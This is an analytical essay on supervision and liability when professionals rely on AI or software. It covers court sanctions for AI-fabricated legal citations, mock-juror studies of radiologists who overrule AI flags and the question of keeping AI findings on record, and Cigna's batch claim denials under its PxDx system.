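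Rankin also remarked that the case might have been closer if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry. That remark could encourage supervisors to only skim a filing. In this case, though, a skim might well have exposed the invented citations, because they had no page references and gave only a year where lawyers normally give a full date.

Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions. Its drafters expected other rules to cover misconduct in those motions, but the other rules don't address false statements of law. Hill's letter concerned discovery, so Kang relied on local rules that incorporate California's ethics rules and on the court's inherent authority over the lawyers who appear before it.

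Judge Anna Manasco faced a harder case in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. A prisoner had sued Alabama's former prisons commissioner, whose lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two discovery motions containing a total of five bad citations. William Cranford drafted both motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford did not normally check citations that his supervisors added, so he checked the additions only for grammar before signing and filing the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, reviewed only one of the motions. He scanned it on a Sunday night and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes.

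Alabama's Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court. Judge Manasco was not sure the rule covered statements that were false because nobody had verified them, and she declined to extend it. Under that rule alone, not checking might have protected all three lawyers. She relied instead on her inherent authority, which required bad faith or something tantamount to it, and found that all three met that standard. In Lunsford's case she cited his senior position, his habit of assuming that other people verified citations, and his request, a few hours after her order, to be excused from the hearing. A Delaware judge seems unlikely to find bad faith in a director who had skimmed a report.

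Manasco released two lawyers whose names were also on the motions. Cranford had added Lynette Potter's name by mistake. Daniel Chism had received the drafts by email and not reviewed them, but reviewing them was not his job. He was an associate who supervised nobody, and nothing suggested that he had let anyone use his signature.

She also released Butler Snow. Since June 2023 the firm had required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using such tools for research, and to check the results fully. Lunsford, one of those leaders, told the court that he had never received a request and that the firm had made its limits abundantly clear. But he would also have received no requests if his lawyers were ignoring the policy, as Reeves was.

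### A review that found nothing

A supervisor who says he did review the work presents a different problem. Justice Linda Kevins faced this defense in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), a New York state lawsuit over a house that had collapsed during construction. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, a lawyer for the architect, had joined the bar the year before. Her filing cited two cases that do not exist and two real cases that do not support her argument, and it included an invented quotation. She said she had copied the material from another lawyer's brief on Westlaw without verifying it. Kevins suspected that she had also used AI.

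Thomas Fleming, her supervisor, told the court that nothing he saw at his level of review had indicated copying or improper use of AI. Kevins fined both lawyers and ordered the firm to pay some of the other side's legal fees, but she did not refer anyone for discipline.

Kevins did not specify how closely Fleming should have read the filing. She relied on his admission that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although his firm had recently acquired Westlaw's AI version. In her view, a supervisor who doesn't know how to use a tool can't properly supervise an associate who uses it. A partner therefore can't avoid responsibility by staying ignorant of the technology.

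Her second reason was Fleming's conduct after the other side exposed the citations. He and a senior colleague helped revise Kiousenterlis's letter to the court, which apologized for "citation inaccuracies" but did not admit that the cases were fictitious or explain where they came from. Kevins treated this as a further failure of supervision.

Unlike Butler Snow, Fleming's firm got little benefit from its written AI policy. The policy did not cover copying from someone else's brief, which Fleming conceded might be a gap. New York places the duty to supervise on firms as well as individual lawyers, which may help explain the different result.

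Fleming's letter suggests that a lawyer has the most reason to avoid checking citations after filing. Before filing, deleting an invented case usually costs her almost nothing, whereas the house survey manager had to pay $5,000 for a repair, so not looking mostly saves her time. After filing, she has to tell the judge about any invented case she finds, and under paragraph (c) a supervisor who learns of the problem becomes responsible if he does nothing.

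Judges can reduce this penalty for finding out by being lenient with people who correct their own mistakes. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) describes a ruling in which another federal magistrate judge in California declined to sanction a lawyer over a suspected invented case because the lawyer had promptly corrected her brief.

### Is a $1,001 fine enough?

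The sanctions in the four cases varied widely, and the courts did not always treat the supervisor more leniently than the person who supplied the citations.

| Case | Person who supplied the citations | Supervisor | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Public admonishment, four hours of training | Admonishment, $1,001, four hours of training | No separate sanction |
| Wadsworth | $3,000, removal from the case | $1,000 | None |
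| Johnson | Public reprimand, removal from the case, bar referral | The same | None |
| Cassata | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 in the other side's fees |

In Wadsworth, Goody also paid $1,000. In Johnson, Cranford received the same sanctions as his two supervisors.

In his order on Cervantes, Kang quoted an Indiana court's remark that checking whether the citations in a brief were valid would have taken "only a few minutes". Suppose, for illustration, that the check takes a partner six minutes and her time is worth $400 an hour, so it costs $40. Suppose also that one brief in fifty contains an invented case and that somebody notices half of them. The chance of a sanction is then 1 percent, and a $1,001 fine has an expected cost of about $10. On money alone, she should skip the check unless a sanction would cost her more than $4,000. Reading every case might take two and a half hours, or $1,000,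 and would pay only if a sanction cost her more than $100,000.

Besides the fine, Webb's four hours of training would cost him $1,600 at $400 an hour, and he also spent time on two written responses and a hearing. This probably brings the total above $4,000, though nowhere near $100,000. Kang's order that Webb pay personally also matters, because a partner who expects the firm or an insurer to cover a fine has less reason to check the work.

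Kang did not explain the odd dollar, but may have wanted to leave no doubt that the fine was large enough to report. The State Bar of California's *Attorney's Report of Judicial Sanctions* (2026) exempts lawyers from reporting fines below $1,000 and sanctions for discovery failures. Courts must notify the bar of most sanctions of $1,000 or more, according to the State Bar's *FAQ*.

Other consequences can be far worse. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who paid only $250 over one nonexistent case. But the judge also referred him to a conduct committee, struck his motions for preliminary approval of a settlement and found him inadequate to represent the class. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that Manasco required the three Butler Snow lawyers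 to give her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. A litigator would probably pay much more than $1,001 to avoid that.

A sanction can also limit where a lawyer works. Lawyers need a court's permission to appear in a state where they have no license, and Rankin revoked Ayala's. Courts commonly ask applicants about past discipline, so one sanction may lead to refusals elsewhere, though how often this has happened is unclear. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the Oklahoma federal decision from which Kang took his rule about counsel of record, the judge barred a lawyer for a year from sponsoring out-of-state colleagues. A chart attached to Kevins's decision also lists a $2,000 fine in *Mattox* for a lawyer who had neither drafted nor signed the filings.

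Publicity has less effect if the client doesn't mind. A lawyer from the Alabama attorney general's office told Manasco that Lunsford remained its "counsel of choice". Manasco wrote that reprimands and modest fines have little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer. She also didn't accept the embarrassing press coverage as a reason to reduce the sanctions, or the fact that real cases turned out to support the same arguments, which she called "pure luck".

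It is hard to say which sanctions deter best. Manasco took the continued appearance of invented citations as proof that modest penalties don't work, while Kang inferred from it that sanctions orders are still needed to educate the profession. But the number of cases would also rise if more lawyers used AI or more opponents checked for it, even if every sanction deterred somebody.

With its reputation at stake, Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, where 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more invented ones. At ten minutes a citation and $400 an hour, that work would cost about $160,000. Manasco gave the results as her reason for not suspending the three lawyers from practice in her district. Checking afterward therefore helped the lawyers, but a judge was already asking questions, so the firm had little to gain by staying ignorant.

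### Must a supervisor reread every case?

Webb, Morgan and Lunsford all relied on colleagues they had good reason to trust. Such reliance is arguably reasonable. Partners delegate research because associates do it more cheaply, and if a partner reread every case, the client would pay for the same work twice. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics specialist quoted in the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*, says he doesn't necessarily read every case, "but it's my responsibility if I don't". Leslie Levin, a law professor, adds in the same article that a lawyer generally can't tell from a brief whether somebody used AI to write it.

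The courts let a lawyer delegate the work but not the responsibility for it. They disagree about how much the supervisor must do personally. Kang expects the supervisor to read every filing and check its citations. He quoted a California appeals court that requires the lawyer responsible for submitting a filing to have "personally read and verified" every citation in it, which may mean that only one lawyer has to check them, rather than two. Manasco faulted Lunsford for neither verifying the motion nor asking anyone else to, and observed that even a spot check by Cranford would have exposed the problem.

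How well a spot check works depends on how many citations are false. In Wadsworth, looking up one case at random would have caught the problem eight times out of nine. If a brief has twenty citations and only one is invented, looking up three gives a 15 percent chance of finding it. Confirming that a case exists is so quick that lawyers have little excuse for not checking every citation. The argument about wasted effort applies more strongly to reading each opinion in full. But confirming that cases exist would not have caught the real case that Hill's letter misdescribed, or the two in Kiousenterlis's filing.

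New York's Rule 5.1 sensibly varies the required supervision with the subordinate's experience, the amount of work involved and the likelihood of ethical problems. By that standard, Webb had some reason to leave a colleague of seven years unsupervised on an ordinary discovery letter, but much less reason when the colleague was using a new AI tool for the first time.

A supervisor who relies on someone else's check also needs evidence that it took place. Kang's standing order requires lawyers who use AI to keep records, such as prompts, that can show they complied. But a log of prompts doesn't show that anyone read the cases, and a partner who only asks "did you check these?" will nearly always hear yes. She would learn more by asking for the passage in each opinion that supports the brief, with a database link, and opening a few of the links herself.

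## Radiologists and the recorded AI finding

A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a case exists, but a radiologist looking at a faint patch on a brain scan often has no such test. Some of what she misses looks obvious only afterward. If the patient sues, each side usually hires an expert to argue about whether a competent reader would have seen what she missed.

AI gives the patient's lawyer another kind of evidence. Many hospitals run scans through software that marks suspected abnormalities, and if the hospital keeps the result, the lawyer can usually obtain it in discovery. Suppose the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist reported a normal scan. The flag shows that the bleed was detectable that day and suggests that she saw a warning and dismissed it.

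These are negligence suits, so the radiologist can be liable even if she didn't know about the bleed. But running the software is a way of looking, and its result can increase her legal risk in the same way as the survey manager's note about the roof.

### How mock jurors react to a flag

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge one of two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Missed lung cancer is one of the most common reasons patients sue radiologists, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*.

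Each participant read one of five versions of the case, which differed only in what they said about AI. As Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, explain, participants then answered a single question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff. The results below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

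| What participants read about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It caught the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It caught it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

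On its own, an AI flag hurts the radiologist much more than a clean AI result helps her. She made the same mistake in every version, but the share siding with the plaintiff rose by almost 17 percentage points when the AI had caught the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell by only six points, which could easily be chance.

In the bleed case, participants who knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms were no harder on the radiologist than people who had heard nothing about AI. Knowing the error rates helped the radiologist much less in the cancer case. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity.

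In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein proposes that people tend to think AI is magic, and that learning it makes mistakes leads them to sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the false-alarm result well but the other result less well, because a 1 percent error rate makes the AI sound very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good tool missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

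Both error rates can mislead jurors. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, a tool might catch 10 of them, miss 10 and raise 10 false alarms. Half of its flags would be wrong, and about 1 percent of the 980 scans it cleared would contain a bleed, so both descriptions in the experiment fit a tool that misses half of all bleeds. Yet a flag from this tool raises the chance of a bleed from 2 percent to 50 percent, which is a good reason to look again. Jurors may therefore be too lenient if they excuse a radiologist because half of the flags are false.

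Real jurors would hear far more than these participants did, including expert witnesses, and they would deliberate before voting. A competent defense lawyer would try to tell them about the false alarms. In a trial over a missed bleed, 48.8 percent may therefore be a better guide than 72.9 percent, if the judge admits the error rate and the plaintiff's expert doesn't persuade jurors to discount it.

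### How many misses the AI must prevent

A radiologist who uses AI should miss fewer abnormalities, but the experiment suggests that she may be more likely to lose a lawsuit over each one she still misses. If she missed 100 bleeds without AI and every patient sued, she would lose about 56 of the suits at the rate in the experiment. If she used a tool that flagged every bleed she still missed, she would lose 72.9 percent of the suits, so 77 misses would lead to about the same number of losses. The tool therefore has to prevent about 23 percent of her misses just to keep her expected liability from rising. For lung cancer, the figure is about 17 percent.

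A tool that prevented 15 percent of the radiologist's missed bleeds would spare 15 patients, so for patients' sake she should clearly use it. But she would lose about 62 lawsuits, six more than without it.

The assumption that the AI catches everything she misses is harsh, since many abnormalities are hard for both. If it flags only half of the bleeds she misses, the break-even point falls to between 8 and 13 percent, depending on whether its clean results help her. If jurors hear that half of its flags are false, the penalty disappears for bleeds, and the break-even point for cancer falls to about 11 percent. But a recorded flag makes a case more attractive to a plaintiff's lawyer, so more patients might sue, and the tool would then have to prevent more misses to break even.

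Whether AI tools clear these thresholds depends on whether radiologists trust their findings. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, covers computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. It describes one study in which radiologists had missed 21 percent of cancers, and CAD could have reduced those misses by 77 percent. In another, radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks, and were presumably right to reject most of them.

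Radiologists seem just as skeptical of newer tools. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A radiologist who dismisses nearly every flag benefits little from the tool and leaves a long record of disagreements, and the AI may turn out to have been right in one of them.

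She could avoid the record by not using the tool. But the 56.3 percent figure comes from a case in which nobody mentioned AI, and jurors might be much harsher on a radiologist who had switched off software her hospital owned. Gerald Kolb, a consultant to breast imaging centers, made a similar prediction about CAD in AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* (2005). He thought a jury would reject both likely excuses, that the software cost too much and that the radiologist was just as accurate without it. Going without AI is probably safer for a hospital that never bought it than for a radiologist who turned it off.

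### Why accepting AI advice can look reasonable

Earlier research reached a more optimistic conclusion about malpractice law. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

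Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts routinely appoint a medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. The replication appeared in September 2026, but its data date from 2023 and 2024.

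The table gives the average ratings, sorted by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. But a doctor who rejected that advice in this experiment also gave the unusual dose, so isolating the effect of the AI's advice requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. For either dose, agreeing with the AI raised the doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points in the 2020 sample and by 0.42 points in the 2023 American sample. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in those three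 years, or the two survey companies may have recruited different sorts of people.

When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice earned similar ratings. Tobia and colleagues concluded that the law might even encourage doctors to use AI, although legal scholars had worried that doctors would ignore useful AI advice because the law favors customary treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues agreed that liability is not necessarily a barrier to using AI.

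These findings seem to contradict the missed-bleed experiment, in which AI made things worse for the radiologist, because the studies make different comparisons. Every doctor in the treatment studies received AI advice, and Tobia and colleagues state that their experiment does not address doctors who received none. The missed-bleed experiment includes such a group. In both kinds of study, when a patient was harmed, people judged the doctor more harshly for having gone against the AI.

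The treatment studies had no group without AI, so they also can't show whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor or disagreeing with it hurts her. In the radiology experiment, nearly all of the effect came from disagreement. If that is also true of chemotherapy, having the AI adds little risk for a doctor who always follows it, but it adds risk for one who sometimes overrules it. That would be a problem for supervision, because a supervisor who never overrules the AI adds little.

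Both kinds of study hold the harm constant, but a real doctor can change how likely the harm is. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor may be very confident that the AI's standard advice will injure this patient. Accepting the advice would look more reasonable in court, but rejecting it could still be more likely to avoid a lawsuit, because the patient would be less likely to be injured.

### Should the hospital keep the flag?

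If a flag is legally risky mainly because it leaves a record, a hospital could use the AI and delete its findings. Radiologists were already debating this practice for mammograms in 2005, when an engineer at R2 Technology, a leading vendor of computer-aided detection (CAD), estimated that radiologists had discarded more than 8 million sets of CAD results. Leonard Berlin, who chaired a hospital radiology department, told AuntMinnie that radiologists should record that they used CAD but had no obligation to keep the marks after signing the report. He worried that jurors would take any mark near a cancer as proof of the radiologist's bad judgment.

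Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had served as an expert witness, gave the opposite advice. He argued that the saved marks might show that the software had also missed the cancer or had marked a different spot, and that a radiologist who hadn't kept them would seem to be hiding something. He said "you are better off defending a mistake" than having no data. He also recommended that each practice write down its policy and follow it every time, because keeping some results and deleting others would look bad in court.

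Deleting the AI finding offers less protection than it appears to, because the scan survives and anyone can run software on it later. In an Ohio case, *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, a defense expert ran CAD on the original film for the trial. It did not mark the cancer, and the jury found that the patient's side had not proved negligence. An appeals court ruled in 2004 that such an analysis was not hearsay. A plaintiff's expert could use the same method to show that software can find the abnormality, but that would not show that the radiologist had seen a flag. Software also changes between versions, and even the same version of CAD did not always mark the same film in the same way.

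Professional bodies still disagree about what to keep. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless a physician has incorporated them into the normal reporting process. It leaves retention and purging to each practice's policy. It also tells practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI's output and any disagreement with it, and notes that some states may require them to report the output.

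The advice on storage can be read to mean that a hospital need not keep a flag that the radiologist dismissed and left out of her report, which is the flag a patient's lawyer would want. But the College also suggests that practices monitor how often their radiologists override the AI, which would create a separate record. The College says the document is not meant to set a legal standard of care.

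British guidance leans toward keeping the findings. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, proposes sending AI findings to the hospital's image archive and storing the abnormalities in the database that radiologists use to manage their work. Radiologists would remain legally responsible for interpreting the scan whether or not they had used AI.

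Hospitals have good medical reasons to keep the AI's results. According to *The Role of DICOM in Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease*, European and North American radiology societies jointly recommended storing AI outputs in an auditable form, so that people can investigate errors and notice if the AI gets worse. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, say this is commonly done by comparing the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. A hospital that deletes every flag its radiologists dismissed can no longer make that comparison.

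Keeping the flags may also change how radiologists read. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with fake AI results, some of which were deliberately wrong. The researchers told them before one session that the AI results would be saved in the patient's file, and before another that they would not.

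The AI falsely flagged eight X-rays of patients without cancer. Reading without AI, the radiologists wanted follow-up scans in 51.4 percent of these cases. With AI, this rose to 80.5 percent when they thought the file would not include the AI results and to 86.0 percent when they thought it would. The researchers inferred that radiologists feel safer agreeing with the AI when its finding is on record.

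That difference is statistically significant but tiny. The analysis covered five radiologists, because the sixth had doubted the cover story, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of 40. Seeing the AI's answer had a much larger effect. The radiologists also faced no real lawsuits, and a real one might matter more to them. The jury experiments show how potential jurors judge radiologists, but they didn't measure how radiologists respond to the risk of a lawsuit.

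If radiologists do respond by deferring to the AI, Baird expects patients to undergo more unnecessary scans and tests, with added anxiety and expense, as quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A radiologist who orders a follow-up for every flag ignores none of the AI's findings but exercises little judgment about them.

Some radiologists protect themselves by writing down why they disagree with the AI. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some now explain in their reports why they are overruling a false alarm, and that this slows them down and breeds resentment. An explanation could still be worthwhile for a serious flag, since a reason written that day is much more credible than one produced for a trial, but repeating the same sentence under every false alarm would be worth very little.

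### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein and Baird's team tested another form of protection in an experiment that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a blood thinner and suffers irreversible brain damage.

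The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 people (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) in the double-read version.

Carey points out in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the second figure is close to the 56.3 percent in the earlier experiment's no-AI group. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different experiments, but if it holds, reading twice removes the AI penalty and the tool no longer has to prevent any misses to break even.

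It is less clear why reading twice helps. Carey suggests that the single read looked like passive deference to the machine, which is odd, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Participants might have given her credit for the extra effort, or for forming her own opinion first. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the number and the order of readings at once. The radiologist who read the scan twice arguably deserved more blame, because she missed the same bleed both times. The AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

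Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the time against the lower liability. But a practice could also get the lower liability without doing a real first reading. Participants in the experiment knew that the first reading had taken place because the story said so. A real jury would see a log entry, which a radiologist could create by clicking "normal" on every scan and then opening only the ones the AI flagged. This might be detectable if the log recorded how long each first reading took, or if nearly all of her first opinions were "normal" and changed only when the AI disagreed.

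Virtual Radiologic, a company that reads scans remotely, uses a stricter order. Its AI examines a scan only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI's finding differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back, although the first decides whether to change the report. Because the first reading is the actual report, a radiologist can't treat it as a formality without risking a wrong diagnosis under her own name. If she refuses to change a report that turns out to be wrong, the record is also more damaging, because it includes a colleague's objection as well as the AI's finding.

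The US Food and Drug Administration once required a similar order for mammograms, with radiologists interpreting the images before they saw the CAD marks. The Royal College of Radiologists now proposes instead that the AI's analysis be complete and available before a radiologist starts reading. It makes an exception for trainees, who should be able to hide the AI's marks until they have formed their own view. The same option would let experienced radiologists read the images first too, if their hospitals gave them the time.

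## Insurance doctors and batch denials at Cigna

Doctors who work for American health insurers can reject a claim without looking at anything about the patient, whereas a radiologist who overrules an AI's flag has at least looked at the scan. Many states allow an insurer to refuse payment on medical grounds only if a doctor makes the decision, but such a rule may not specify what making that decision involves. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had its doctors sign denials in batches, and patients are now suing over whether signing counted as making a decision.

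### How PxDx produced a denial

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), using internal documents and interviews with former staff. A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, listed tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for them. Software checked every claim for a listed procedure against the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis wasn't listed for that procedure, the software sent the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who review claims, to sign the denial.

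PxDx is a matching algorithm that looks up entries in a list that people wrote, not a model that learned from data. In its formal answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. The doctor's position is much the same either way, because the software proposes a denial and she signs it.

According to the internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One of them denied 121,000 claims, or nearly 3,000 per working day. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

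Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that PxDx was built to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarized its case, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the suit, describing PxDx as a check on whether a plan covers a treatment and noting Muney's statement that he had helped build a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

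Even by Cigna's account, the doctors worked mainly from codes. The company's best argument is that codes are sometimes enough. If a batch holds fifty claims for the same test, a doctor who knows the policy by heart has a minute to review them all at 1.2 seconds each. But a doctor who only confirms that a code is missing from a list adds very little, because the software has already checked that.

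### What the law required of the doctor

Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The provision doesn't mention opening a file, so a licensed doctor's electronic signature seems to satisfy its wording. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that executives thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", so they asked the company's lawyers, who approved it.

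Other rules were harder to satisfy with a signature alone. California's regulations require insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former state insurance commissioner found it hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would meet that standard. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. The state's regulator said doctors would struggle to comply if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

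A lawyer who signs a federal court filing promises that there has been a reasonable inquiry. A doctor's signature under section 1367.01(e) carries no such promise, so a patient who wants to show that nobody reviewed a claim has to argue about what the word "deny" means.

### What a doctor would have gained by opening a file

A doctor who opened a PxDx file would mostly have lost time. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. A doctor who spent five minutes on each claim could clear about 4,000 in two months of full-time work, compared with the 121,000 that one colleague cleared.

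Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, described pressure to work quickly in Rucker and Armstrong (2024), *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases*. She reviewed cases that nurses had flagged, not PxDx batches, and often found errors in them. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error. She said that in late 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. According to Formulary Watch, a trade publication, Day also said that speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use speed scores to track individual doctors. Her account is one side of an employment dispute, and it shows at most how Cigna treated slow reviewers in a related part of the business.

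A doctor who opened a file could also end up responsible for a reason that someone else could check. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose plan Cigna managed, received a PxDx denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency. That reason gave him much more to argue with than the original denial, which said only that the test was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden wondered how he could document a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

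Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 tests at $350 each, and everyone who appeals wins. Cigna would pay $1,750 instead of $35,000, and would learn of only five of the 100 mistakes. The house survey manager faced a similar calculation, since most buyers never traced their losses to her.

It is unclear how many PxDx denials were wrong. According to ProPublica's follow-up report, a House committee chair pointed out that customers in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to standard Medicare, appealed about one in five refusals to authorize a procedure in advance, and that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. That success rate is a poor guide to the other 95 percent of PxDx cases, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and more willing to fight over an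 operation than a blood test.

### Ignorance, workload or design?

The evidence suggests that the doctors left files unopened mainly because of their workload and the way Cigna designed the process. Cigna gave them a screen for signing denials in batches and a monthly count of how many they had signed. Nobody in ProPublica's reporting describes a doctor who left a file closed for fear of what she would find, and the patients sued the company rather than its doctors. A doctor would also be unlikely to meet the Supreme Court's test for willful blindness unless she thought a particular denial was probably wrong.

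The company's main motive seems to have been cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens before a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than examining it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and projected about 17,800 extra denials a year, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so ordinary reviews would have cost more than they saved. If the law had clearly required a full review, Cigna would probably have kept paying for the tests without looking at the files. That would have spared patients the bills, but some of the money would have gone to tests they didn't need, which Muney says PxDx was meant to prevent.

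Cigna might have been able to afford a quicker look at each claim. Insurers' doctors earn a median of around $300,000 a year, according to a later ProPublica article, so five minutes of a doctor's time costs about $12, excluding overheads and the cost of obtaining records. Workload alone therefore doesn't explain why the doctors opened no files. But if a look had led Cigna to approve a claim, it would also have had to pay for the test, just as finding an error cost the house survey manager $5,000.

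That gave Cigna a reason to prefer ignorance, but it doesn't prove that Cigna acted on that reason. Unlike Pentalpha, which hid the copied fryer from its own lawyer, Cigna apparently told its lawyers what it planned. It also knew roughly how quickly its doctors worked, because it counted their denials every month, but it may have avoided learning how many of those denials were mistaken. An internal estimate of that number, or an executive's refusal to commission one, would be much better evidence of strategic ignorance than the 1.2-second figure.

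### Whether pushing a button counts as review

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage he had to take the patients' factual allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

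The patients alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, because they used PxDx. Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, since it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He rejected it even assuming that Cigna was entitled to considerable deference in interpreting its own plans.

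Drozd found the same problem under section 1367.01(e). On the facts alleged, the algorithm was denying the claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. A signature therefore isn't always enough to make a denial the doctor's own. He did not say how much examination would be enough, so the order gives little guidance to an insurer whose doctors spend thirty seconds on each claim.

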